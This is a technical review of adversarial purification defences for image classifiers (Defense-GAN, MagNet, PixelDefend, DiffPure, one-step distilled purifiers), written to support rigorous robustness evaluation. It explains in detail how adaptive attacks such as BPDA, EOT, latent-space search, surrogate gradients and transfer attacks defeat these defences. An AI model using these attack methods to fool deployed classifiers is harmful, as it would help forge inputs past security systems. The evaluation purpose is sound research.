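| Arrangement | New classifier | New classes | New input source |
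|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training, as in Defense-GAN with a classifier trained on originals | Only the new classifier | Classifier, and the GAN if it can't reproduce the new classes | GAN, and the classifier if its own accuracy falls |
| Classifier trained on reconstructions | New classifier, on stored reconstructions | GAN, then classifier on new reconstructions | GAN, then classifier on new reconstructions |
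| Denoiser trained on the classifier's features | New classifier; a new denoiser may add about a point | Classifier; the old denoiser may still work | Denoiser, and the classifier if its own accuracy falls |
| AToP | New classifier, then purifier fine-tuning | Classifier, then purifier fine-tuning | GAN and its fine-tuning, and the classifier if its own accuracy falls |
| AID-Purifier | New classifier, then discriminator | Classifier, then discriminator | Discriminator, and first the classifier if its own accuracy falls |
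| SOAP | Encoder and both parts that use it | Encoder and both parts that use it | Encoder and both parts that use it |
| Joint adversarial training | Both networks | Both networks | Both networks |

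## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows about the purifier

The purified system $f(g(x))$ is a classifier, so it can have its own adversarial examples. A test that attacks the classifier $f$ alone and then passes the results through the purifier $g$ only measures whether the purifier can remove attacks made for a different system.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. The ImageNet denoiser of Liao and colleagues kept accuracy at 75.2% under attacks that changed each value by at most 4/255 and targeted only the classifier. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) applied ordinary PGD to the denoiser and classifier together, under the same limit, and accuracy fell to 0%. The attack could also make the system return a wrong label chosen in advance. It needed no new technique, because the denoiser is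 an ordinary network with usable gradients.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They consider resisting such an attacker the bare minimum, and say it does not suggest that a defence will survive further attacks.

### How an attacker gets gradients through a purifier

PGD needs to know how the loss changes when the input changes. For a purified system, the chain rule gives

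$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = g(x)},$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. If the purifier is a one-pass network, such as MagNet's autoencoder or APE-GAN's generator, standard software computes this automatically. The evaluator simply runs an existing attack on the combined network.

Other purifiers have no usable $J_g$. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this problem obfuscated gradients. Gradient attacks then fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. There are three kinds:

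- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the purifier includes a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the purifier makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long loops. The derivative of a loop is a product with one factor per step, and 200 factors of 0.9 multiply to less than a billionth.

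For missing or unusable gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, but uses a simpler function in its place when computing the gradient. A purifier's output usually resembles its input, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, which gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}.$$

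The attacker purifies the current image, finds a change to the purified image that would make the classifier less accurate, and makes that change to the unpurified image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

Suppose an image has one pixel, the purifier rounds its brightness to the nearest tenth, and the classifier outputs "bright" if the result is above 0.55. A pixel of 0.62 is rounded to 0.6 and classified as "bright". Tiny changes to the pixel don't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD never changes the pixel. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, so it gets a nonzero gradient and darkens the pixel. With steps of 0.04, the pixel goes to 0.58, which still rounds to 0.6, and then to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5. The output changes to "dark" after a total change of 0.08, which shows that the rounding kept PGD from finding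 this adversarial example but didn't remove it.

For random purifiers, evaluators use expectation over transformation (EOT). If $t$ is one random version of the purifier, the attacker targets the average result over many versions:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

A gradient from one run of the purifier partly reflects that run's random choices, which will differ next time. Averaging the gradients from 100 independent runs reduces this random part to about a tenth of its size. The attacker only needs to make random choices in the same way as the purifier, not predict the ones it will make. If the purifier is both random and hard to differentiate, the attacker can combine EOT and BPDA.

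### MagNet and APE-GAN

Meng and Chen had already found that MagNet's autoencoder gave no protection against a white-box attack. When they trained the Carlini-Wagner attack on the autoencoder, every adversarial example succeeded. They therefore relied on keeping the parameters secret and choosing at random among several autoencoders, which raised accuracy from 0% to 80% in their grey-box test.

Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet without using its secret parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders and looked for changes to images that would fool the classifier behind all of them and pass their detectors. To leave a safety margin, they set their detectors to reject 1% of clean images, although the real MNIST detectors rejected only 0.1%. They then submitted the changed images to a defence with 16 different autoencoders.

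The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, even though it had to produce a specific, randomly chosen wrong label for each image. MagNet did force the attacker to make larger changes. The average $\ell_2$ distance from the original rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner hadn't tuned their attack, so a tuned one would probably need smaller changes.

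Breaking APE-GAN took even less work. Carlini and Wagner ran their standard attack on the generator and classifier together, and it succeeded on every image from both datasets. The adversarial images' average distance from the originals rose only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST, and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

Before purification, the attacked images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals. Afterwards the average was 5.8, so APE-GAN had moved them further away. Both distances are larger than the averages in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why. Purification also made faint lines that the attack had added more pronounced. The generator had learned to repair FGSM examples made for a classifier, and nothing in its training prevented other small changes from causing large errors in its output.

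### PixelDefend

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to attack PixelDefend and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier together. Accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the 46% Song and colleagues reported at nearly the same budget. Athalye and colleagues used a slightly newer version of the PixelCNN but kept the same cleaning procedure.

They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone. This casts doubt on the 70% that Song and colleagues reported for such a combination, since their attacks targeted only the classifier.

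### Adversarial examples that the generator can produce

Defense-GAN was harder to break. Athalye and colleagues tested it on MNIST because its developers hadn't shown that it worked on CIFAR-10.

The first is about an ideal version of the defence, in which the search always finds the closest image that the generator can make. Suppose the attacker chooses an adversarial image $x'$ that the generator can already produce, so that $x' = G(z')$ for some $z'$. Then

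$$\min_z \|G(z) - x'\|_2 = \|G(z') - x'\|_2 = 0,$$

and a perfect projection returns $x'$ unchanged. The classifier receives exactly the image that fools it.

To find such images, Athalye and colleagues changed $z$ instead of changing pixels directly. They started from the $z$ whose image was closest to the original $x$, and minimised

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label and $c$ sets how much this matters. The attack never has to differentiate through Defense-GAN's search, only through the generator. It found an adversarial example every time, in under a minute per image. The average distance from the original was about 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required, so even a perfect Defense-GAN would only have made the attacker change the image somewhat more.

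This is a problem for any defence that moves images back to the manifold, because the classifier can also make mistakes on images that the generator can produce. A better generator wouldn't necessarily help, because it can produce more images, and some of those may be adversarial too. The classifier has to become more reliable on the generator's images.

The second finding is that the real defence often labelled these images correctly. Its search starts from random points and doesn't return exactly to $z'$, so the classifier receives a slightly different image. This difference was often enough to undo the attack, so some of Defense-GAN's robustness was an accidental result of search error.

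Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real search with BPDA, which lowered accuracy to 55%. They reported this as only a partial success. This defence was the only one of the seven with obfuscated gradients in their study that they couldn't break completely.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, finished the job by allowing for the search's errors. They looked for a $z$ whose image would still fool the classifier after small random changes:

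$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\ell_{\text{wrong}}\Big(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051 .$$

Here $\tau$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its size, and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ is high when the classifier ranks a wrong label above the correct one. The attack averages over 100 noise samples at each step, as in EOT. If all the images around $G(z)$ fool the classifier, the exact point where the search ends matters much less.

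Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images fell to 3% with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, 20,000 search steps and 20 starts. With the original 200 steps and 10 starts, repeated searches gave more varied results, so Jalal and colleagues tried six noise sizes from 1 to 3.5, and accuracy fell to 5%.

The budget in these tests is fairly generous. Multiplying 0.0051 by the 784 pixels gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 4.0, whereas fooling the undefended classifier takes 1.45 on average. That is enough to turn 16 white pixels black, which might make some digits ambiguous even to a person. The 3% therefore doesn't show how well Defense-GAN would resist much smaller changes. But the 55% result used the same limit, so we can fairly conclude that most of the remaining robustness came from the weakness of the earlier attack.

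### The defenders' arguments

The developers of these purifiers knew that someone might attack the whole system, and gave reasons to think it would be difficult. One reason was that an attacker would have to differentiate through a long search. Samangouei and colleagues pointed out that carrying the gradient back through all of Defense-GAN's search steps becomes increasingly impractical as the number of steps grows. Song and colleagues tried this kind of attack on PixelDefend. Attacking 100 images took about ten hours, and the gradients vanished, so the attacked images were identical to the originals.

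BPDA and the search over $z$ avoid this calculation. Even with it, an attack takes ten hours for 100 images, or six minutes per image, which wouldn't deter someone who wants to get one forged document past a classifier. Athalye and colleagues also argue that making an attack slower doesn't make a defence more robust, and that a test shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power.

Song and colleagues also noted that gradient descent had trouble making images more probable under their PixelCNN, and expected the same difficulty to hinder gradient attacks. But an attacker can use BPDA, which requires only the purifier's output and a rough idea of how that output changes with the input, without solving the purifier's optimisation problem.

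A third argument applies only to two-stage training. Because the purifier and classifier learn separately, Song and colleagues expected the changes that make an image more probable to be mostly unrelated to the changes that cause a wrong label, which should make it hard to fool both networks at once. This doesn't really follow, because if the two directions are unrelated, or perpendicular, a small step towards a wrong label leaves the image's probability almost unchanged. The attacker would have more trouble if every step towards a wrong label also made the image much less probable, but separate training doesn't cause that.

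APE-GAN trains its generator and classifier separately, and one attack fooled the pair every time. Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet with adversarial examples made to fool its classifier behind 32 autoencoders at once, and these also worked on autoencoders the attack hadn't used. Separate training didn't stop either attack, though it may partly explain why attackers had to make larger changes to the inputs.

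The most reasonable argument is that real attackers know less than a white-box test assumes. A company can keep its parameters on its own servers, and *MagNet* compares its random choice of autoencoder to a secret key in cryptography. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fail under a white-box attack might still work against a weaker attacker, testing nine defences against black-box attackers who adapt to each one.

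Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep some things secret, but not its design. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a standard rule in security. A good secret must also be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet these conditions. MagNet's parameters may be hard to extract, but the attack on MagNet didn't need them. The same weakness would probably affect the autoencoders that Li and colleagues proposed keeping in reserve, since an attacker can train similar ones.

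Weaker attackers are still worth testing if the defender expects them, but the test has to give them the design and let them train their own copy. Carlini and Wagner recommend this for grey-box claims. Attacks on an undefended classifier are a poor substitute for such a test.

### Defences that optimise at test time

Later purifiers had many of the same problems. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run an extra calculation for each input, usually an optimisation. Seven of them purify the image, and the other two change the classifier's internal calculations.

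The seven include SOAP, AID-Purifier and a purifier by Yoon and colleagues that adds noise and then removes it with a trained network. ATLD+ moves the image towards what a discriminator classifies as clean. HD changes the image to raise the classifier's loss summed over all classes, which should disturb wrong predictions more than right ones. The anti-adversary method raises the classifier's confidence in its first prediction. The last, a contrastive method, compares altered copies of the image with each other and with other images.

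The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The last column compares the time per image with that of the classifier alone.

| Purifier | Originally reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| ATLD+ | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
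| AID-Purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| HD | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Contrastive method | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |

The first three purifiers improve a classifier that had little or no robustness, but none reaches the 49.3% that AID-Purifier's adversarially trained classifier achieves alone. The other four start with a robust classifier, and none improves it. The small losses for HD and the contrastive method could be due to chance, since these tests typically used 1,000 images, but AID-Purifier's loss of 5.5 points is less likely to be. The two defences that aren't purifiers did no better. One lowered a robust classifier's accuracy from 53.9% to 52.2%, and the other reached 5.6% against an attack with a budget of only 2/255.

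The anti-adversary method has the best re-tested accuracy in the table, but all of that accuracy comes from the classifier. The method makes the classifier more confident in its first answer. This can't correct a wrong answer, but it flattens the loss, which makes gradient attacks fail. Croce and colleagues tested the method with RayS, an attack that uses only the final label and makes up to 10,000 queries, and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the purifier.

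For SOAP, they adapted BPDA to the purifier's inner loop by averaging the gradients at the images produced along the way, rather than using only the gradient at the final purified image. This steers the whole process towards a wrong label. For the purifier of Yoon and colleagues, they found that BPDA was unnecessary and had made the original test too weak, so they differentiated through the purifier directly and averaged over 200 random runs.

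AID-Purifier helped the weak SVHN classifier. With a perturbation budget of 12/255, an attack on the classifier alone left accuracy at 10.5% without the purifier and 62.0% with it. Attacking both lowered the 62.0% to 29.1%, and a longer attack with more restarts lowered it to 25.0%. This was still better than having no purifier, but Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from ordinary adversarial training without one.

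The defences also slow inference substantially. A server that classifies 1,000 images per second would classify about two per second with SOAP. Croce and colleagues still think that optimising at test time could improve robustness, especially if it adds more computation for the attacker than for the defender, but none of the nine defences showed this.

### Warning signs in a published evaluation

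A reviewer can often find signs of a weak test without running any code. The first five signs below come from Athalye and colleagues, and the sixth comes from Croce and colleagues.

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps. PGD can do everything FGSM can and more, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. This happened in SOAP's original tests.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. With one MNIST classifier, Defense-GAN kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM, but only 93.1% and 91.4% under black-box FGSM with the same budget. The white-box attacker even knew the random starting points, so the attack had plenty of information but no useful gradients.
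- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change don't always succeed. Such an attacker could replace the image with a different digit, so accuracy should fall to zero. Defense-GAN kept at least 91.6% on MNIST under a Carlini-Wagner attack of this kind.
- Random changes succeed where gradient attacks fail. In the rounding example above, about one in 16 random changes of up to 0.08 gives the wrong answer, while PGD never does.
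- A much larger budget barely makes the attack more successful.
- AutoAttack does worse than plain PGD when attacks are made on the classifier and then passed to the purifier. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so the test may consist mostly of clean images. For the contrastive method, this gave 67.0%, while an attack that kept its best attempts gave 63.9%.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break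 them.

### The minimum test to ask for

A leaderboard may be of little help to a buyer. RobustBench, a standard ranking of robust classifiers, excludes random defences and those that optimise at test time. The buyer therefore needs a test of the particular system on offer, which should include at least the following:

1. A precise claim that gives the dataset, norm, budget, robust accuracy and what the attacker knows. The attacker should know the full design and the parameters, but not random numbers drawn afresh for each image.
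2. Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and time per image for the classifier alone and for the complete system. If there is a detector, an attacked image should count as a success for the attacker only if it passes the detector and gets a wrong label.
3. Attacks made on the classifier alone and on similar classifiers, then passed to the complete system. These should keep the most damaging change found, even if it didn't fool the original classifier.
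4. A gradient attack on the complete system, with several losses and restarts and enough steps for the result to stop improving. Random purifiers need EOT. If gradients are unusable, the evaluator should try BPDA with more than one replacement for the purifier.
5. An attack that uses only the system's outputs, such as RayS or Square, which needs the class scores.
6. An attack designed for this purifier. For a GAN, it should search for adversarial images that the generator can produce and allow for errors in the projection.
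7. The worst result for each image across all attacks. If two attacks each fool the system on 40% of images but never on the same ones, robust accuracy is 20%, although each attack alone suggests 60%.
8. Results for increasing budgets, up to one large enough to bring accuracy to zero.

This test takes a long time when the purifier is slow. At Defense-GAN's original speed of 0.675 seconds per image, a BPDA attack with 1,000 steps takes about 11 minutes per image, or nearly eight days for 1,000 images on one card. Averaging over ten random runs at each step would take ten times as long. A seller may offer a shorter attack to save time, but the result is weaker evidence of how well the defence works.

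The buyer should also ask for the code and trained parameters, and have someone other than the developer design the attack in step 6. If the developer changes the purifier afterwards, that person has to attack the new version.

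## Using a diffusion model or a one-pass network instead of a GAN

Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model solves several problems. The defender can often download a trained model, which covers more of the data than a GAN, and doesn't have to search for a generated image that matches the input. But purification is still slow, and its robustness is so hard to test that early results greatly overstated it. Later designs clean an image in a single step, but they usually require a separate training stage again.

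### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training examples. Each one is a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ mixed in at a random level $t$, which gives a noisy image $x_t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise, and training minimises the squared error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\big].$$

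Training a diffusion model is ordinary regression with a fixed target, so there is no discriminator to keep in balance with a generator. The loss also includes every training image, so it rises if the model handles a rare kind of image badly, whereas a GAN's generator can leave such images out with almost no increase in its loss.

In DiffPure, Nie and colleagues use a trained diffusion model as follows:

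1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost nothing but noise).
2. Mix noise into the input image $x$ in one go: $x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises.
3. Estimate the noise with the network, remove a little of it, and add a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Repeat step 3 until the noise level is back at 0.
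5. Give the result to the classifier.

DiffPure starts partway through the diffusion model's denoising process, with much of the input still present, rather than from pure noise as it would to generate a new image. The output therefore keeps the overall picture without Defense-GAN's search.

Using a version of the reverse process without the fresh noise in step 3 lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 39.9%. Nie and colleagues think the randomness protects against adaptive attacks. It may, but it also makes a purifier harder to attack properly, so part of the difference could come from a weak test.

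### Choosing the noise level

A diffusion purifier must add enough noise to remove the attack without destroying the picture. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied the noise from 30 to 300 steps of a 1,000-step model, which raised the noise variance from 0.012 to 0.606.

Diffusion models usually rescale colours to run from −1 to 1, so an attack of 8/255 changes each value by about 0.063. Suppose the picture shows a cat against a wall, and the two differ in brightness by 0.5. Step 2 shrinks both the attack and the contrast, and adds noise:

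| Noising steps | Attack | Contrast between cat and wall | Typical size of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.062 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.039 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

After 30 steps, the noise is less than twice as large as the attack. After 100 steps, it is more than five times as large as the attack but still smaller than the image's contrast. After 300 steps, it is more than twice the contrast. The model can still find a large cat by comparing many pixels, but the noise hides fine details such as whiskers, so the model has to generate new ones.

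The attack is also spread over many pixels, so noise alone doesn't erase it. Suppose a linear classifier adds up all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with weights of equal size, and an attack pushes every value in the harmful direction. After 100 noising steps, the attack moves the total by $0.059 \times 3{,}072 \approx 180$ times the weight. The noise typically moves it by only $0.32 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 18$ times the weight, because its random signs mostly cancel. The purifier therefore works only if the diffusion model doesn't redraw the attacker's pattern when it rebuilds the image, and an attacker can look for patterns that it does redraw.

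The theory behind DiffPure leaves room for this. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases, but *DBLP* points out that they only really meet at noise levels that destroy too much of the picture. Nie and colleagues also prove, under an assumption about the network, that with high probability

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\,C_2 ,$$

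where $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ the purified one, $\delta$ the attack, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. With no noise, $\gamma$ is 0 and the limit equals the size of the attack. More noise only raises it. The formula therefore limits the damage that purification can do, but doesn't show that it removes any of the attack. Neither result guarantees the label, as a certified defence would.

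The defender has to choose $t^*$ by experiment. On CIFAR-10, increasing it from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under a BPDA attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. Nie and colleagues used 0.15 for ImageNet, and 0.4 or 0.5 for face photographs with an attack budget of 16/255. The best $t^*$ depends on the attack, so it is as hard to choose in advance as the length of Defense-GAN's search.

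### Using a ready-made model

Nie and colleagues built DiffPure from existing diffusion models and classifiers without any further training, so the defender does not have to train a GAN or deal with training failures such as mode collapse.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" also compared DiffPure with GAN purifiers on face photographs, where GANs do well. The classifier predicted whether the person wore glasses. To find a generated face that matched the photograph, each GAN purifier used a search, an encoder, or an encoder followed by a search.

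| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| GAN with search | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN with encoder and search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN with encoder | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| DiffPure, $t^* = 0.5$ | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The two purifiers that search have the best clean accuracy and by far the worst robust accuracy. This fits the pattern in Defense-GAN, where a closer match to the attacked image also reproduces more of the attack. DiffPure does not search for a close match to its input. Its lead is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because later tests showed that BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers.

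A ready-made diffusion model still has to be trained on data similar to the user's. Du and colleagues purified the inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on different sets of photographs. With a model trained on pictures of food, clean accuracy was 82.8% and robust accuracy only 7.7%. A model trained on CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gave 90.4% and 37.9%, about the same as one trained on CIFAR-10 (90.8% and 35.5%). Someone with photographs of everyday objects can therefore skip the training stage, but someone with gene expression data probably has to train a diffusion model on however few examples there are.

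The mismatch with the classifier also remains, but it is small, and the defender can reduce it with more computation. In tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 88.8%. Purifying each image 50 times and averaging the classifier's outputs raised it to 93.3%.

### Why early tests overstated robustness

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with its own gradients. Ordinary backpropagation stores the result of every denoising step, which takes more memory than a graphics card has, so they used the adjoint method. It computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process, and it needs the same memory however many steps there are. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% under AutoAttack with these gradients, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture and no extra data.

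The adjoint method gives exact gradients in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim replaced it with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so they attacked a version with few steps, where ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They then ran the resulting adversarial examples through the full purifier. The attack used 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs (expectation over transformation).

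The following results are all for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Purifier treated as if it changed nothing | 81.5% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.4% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.6% | Lee and Kim |
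| PGD | Surrogate process | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD | Exact | 41.8% | Du and colleagues |

Better gradients and the choice of attack each account for much of the fall. AutoAttack is the standard test for ordinary classifiers, but with surrogate gradients it was almost 17 points weaker than plain PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaged gradients for diffusion purifiers.

At 46.8%, DiffPure is well below the adversarially trained classifier it had appeared to beat. Other purifiers lost even more. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that uses the input image to guide the denoising, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. DISCO, which purifies without a diffusion model, fell from 47.2% to 0%.

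### Testing with exact gradients

In 2026, Du and colleagues published a way to get exact gradients. Their framework, MEFA, saves only the image and the random noise from each purification step. It then works backward through the steps, recomputing each one to find its gradient, and combines the gradients with the chain rule. This takes about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, but the graphics card only has to hold the calculations for one step at a time. In a test on another iterative purifier, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while MEFA handled 1,500.

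On CIFAR-10, exact gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about five points compared with Lee and Kim's result, so attacks using the surrogate process had already exposed most of the weakness. In the same experiments, accuracy under BPDA was 86.1%, more than twice the figure with exact gradients. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy with a ResNet-50 was 22%, down from the 40.9% that Nie and colleagues had reported. With a larger classifier, it fell from 44.4% to 34%. The ImageNet figures are rough because the test used only 100 images.

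At least one early result was closer to later measurements. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Du and colleagues measured 70.0% with one purification per image, and 77.7% when they averaged over 50 purifications.

A test can also make a random purifier look weaker than it is. If an attack makes many attempts and the evaluator stops at the first wrong label, some of the successes are due only to unlucky draws of noise. Du and colleagues therefore save the attacked images and purify them again with fresh noise. When they applied this check to DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure, DiffPure's accuracy rose from the published 46.9% to 61.6%.

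One fresh purification isn't enough to measure robust accuracy reliably. In three trials on the same 60 images, it ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. A buyer should ask how many purifications a published figure uses, and whether the product will use as many.

The remaining obstacle is that an attack with 100 steps can take several days, so few people will repeat the test, let alone run it after every change to the purifier.

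### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

An attacker may not need access to the defender's purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) made attacks on one purifier and tried them unchanged on eight others. The first purifier was a diffusion model with only three denoising steps, so its exact gradients take little compute. Every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knew. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and the test used 500 ImageNet-style photographs that every system labelled correctly before the attack.

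The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded, for some of the eight:

| Purifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack on the three-step purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The transferred attack succeeded on an average of 79.5% of images across all eight purifiers. Each attacked image took 2.3 minutes to make. The attacks used plain PGD with averaged gradients and no special technique to help them transfer.

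Attacks crafted against simple blurring filters succeeded only about 7% to 16% of the time against the diffusion purifiers DiffPure, ContrastDiff and SSNI. A proposed explanation is that strong purifiers suppress changes in most parts of an image and leave roughly the same parts sensitive. An attack on a strong purifier has to change those sensitive parts, while an attack on a blurring filter can rely on changes that a stronger purifier removes.

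The same measurements explain why BPDA fails. Diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, and BPDA assumes that they don't.

These results weaken the case for keeping the purifier secret, much as the attack on MagNet's hidden autoencoders did. Defenders who download a public model may be the most exposed, because the attacker can download it too. The experiment didn't include GAN purifiers, so it is unclear whether attacks would transfer as well between a GAN and a diffusion model. A defender gains some protection if the attacker doesn't know the classifier.

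### Purifying in one step

DiffPure's time grows with the noise level, and Nie and colleagues say that it is too slow for real-time use. The most common remedy is consistency distillation. It trains a second network, the student, to jump from a noisy image to a clean one in a single step. For a student $f$ and any two noise levels $t$ and $t'$ on the same path from noise to a clean image, the aim is

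$$f(x_t, t) = f(x_{t'}, t').$$

During training, the original diffusion model takes an image from one noise level to a slightly lower one, and the student must produce the same output for both versions. Matching the outputs at neighbouring noise levels links the highest level to the lowest, where the output is the image itself.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* adapts this to attacked images in a purifier called OSCP. It starts from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works on a compressed version $z$ of each picture. In place of ordinary noise, the training images contain noise plus an attack $\delta$ on a ResNet-50:

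$$z_t^* = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon + \delta),$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ plays the same part as $\alpha$ in DiffPure. The student learns to remove both. A small extra loss pulls its output towards the clean image. At test time, OSCP also gives the model a map of the edges in the input, which helps it to preserve shapes at a high noise level. The map comes from the attacked image, though, so an attacker may be able to influence it.

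This method therefore needs a separate training stage again, along with a classifier, its labels and a choice of attack. The stage is modest, with 20,000 rounds of four images each, and updates only a small set of added parameters. It may also be unnecessary. In a test on 500 images, a ready-made one-step model without the special training or the edge map reached 72.4% robust accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the complete system, a difference of 13 images.

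*DBLP* follows nearly the same plan but combines edge maps at several scales and gives the attack a different weight in the training images:

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{a}} .$$

Here $a$ stands for $\bar\alpha_t$, and $b$ is its value at the highest noise level. The weight is largest at that level, where $a = b$ and the weight equals $\sqrt{b}$. Almost nothing of the picture is left there, so $b$ is close to zero and the training images contain hardly any of the attack. This purifier's good results may therefore come more from distillation and the edge maps than from training on attacks.

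The table compares the two with DiffPure on ImageNet. The classifier is a ResNet-50 in every row except one, which uses a vision transformer.

| | DiffPure | OSCP | *DBLP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.8% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | 73.0% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Diff-PGD, 10 steps, ε = 8/255 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| Same attack, vision transformer | 16.6% | 34.1% | 38.2% |
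| Seconds per image, OSCP's tests | 11 | 0.1 | – |
| Seconds per image, *DBLP*'s tests | 53 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both sets of timings show the speed-up, although they differ by a factor of five to eight. The speed-up is even larger for big images. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and a noise level of 0.25, DiffPure took about six minutes and OSCP half a second.

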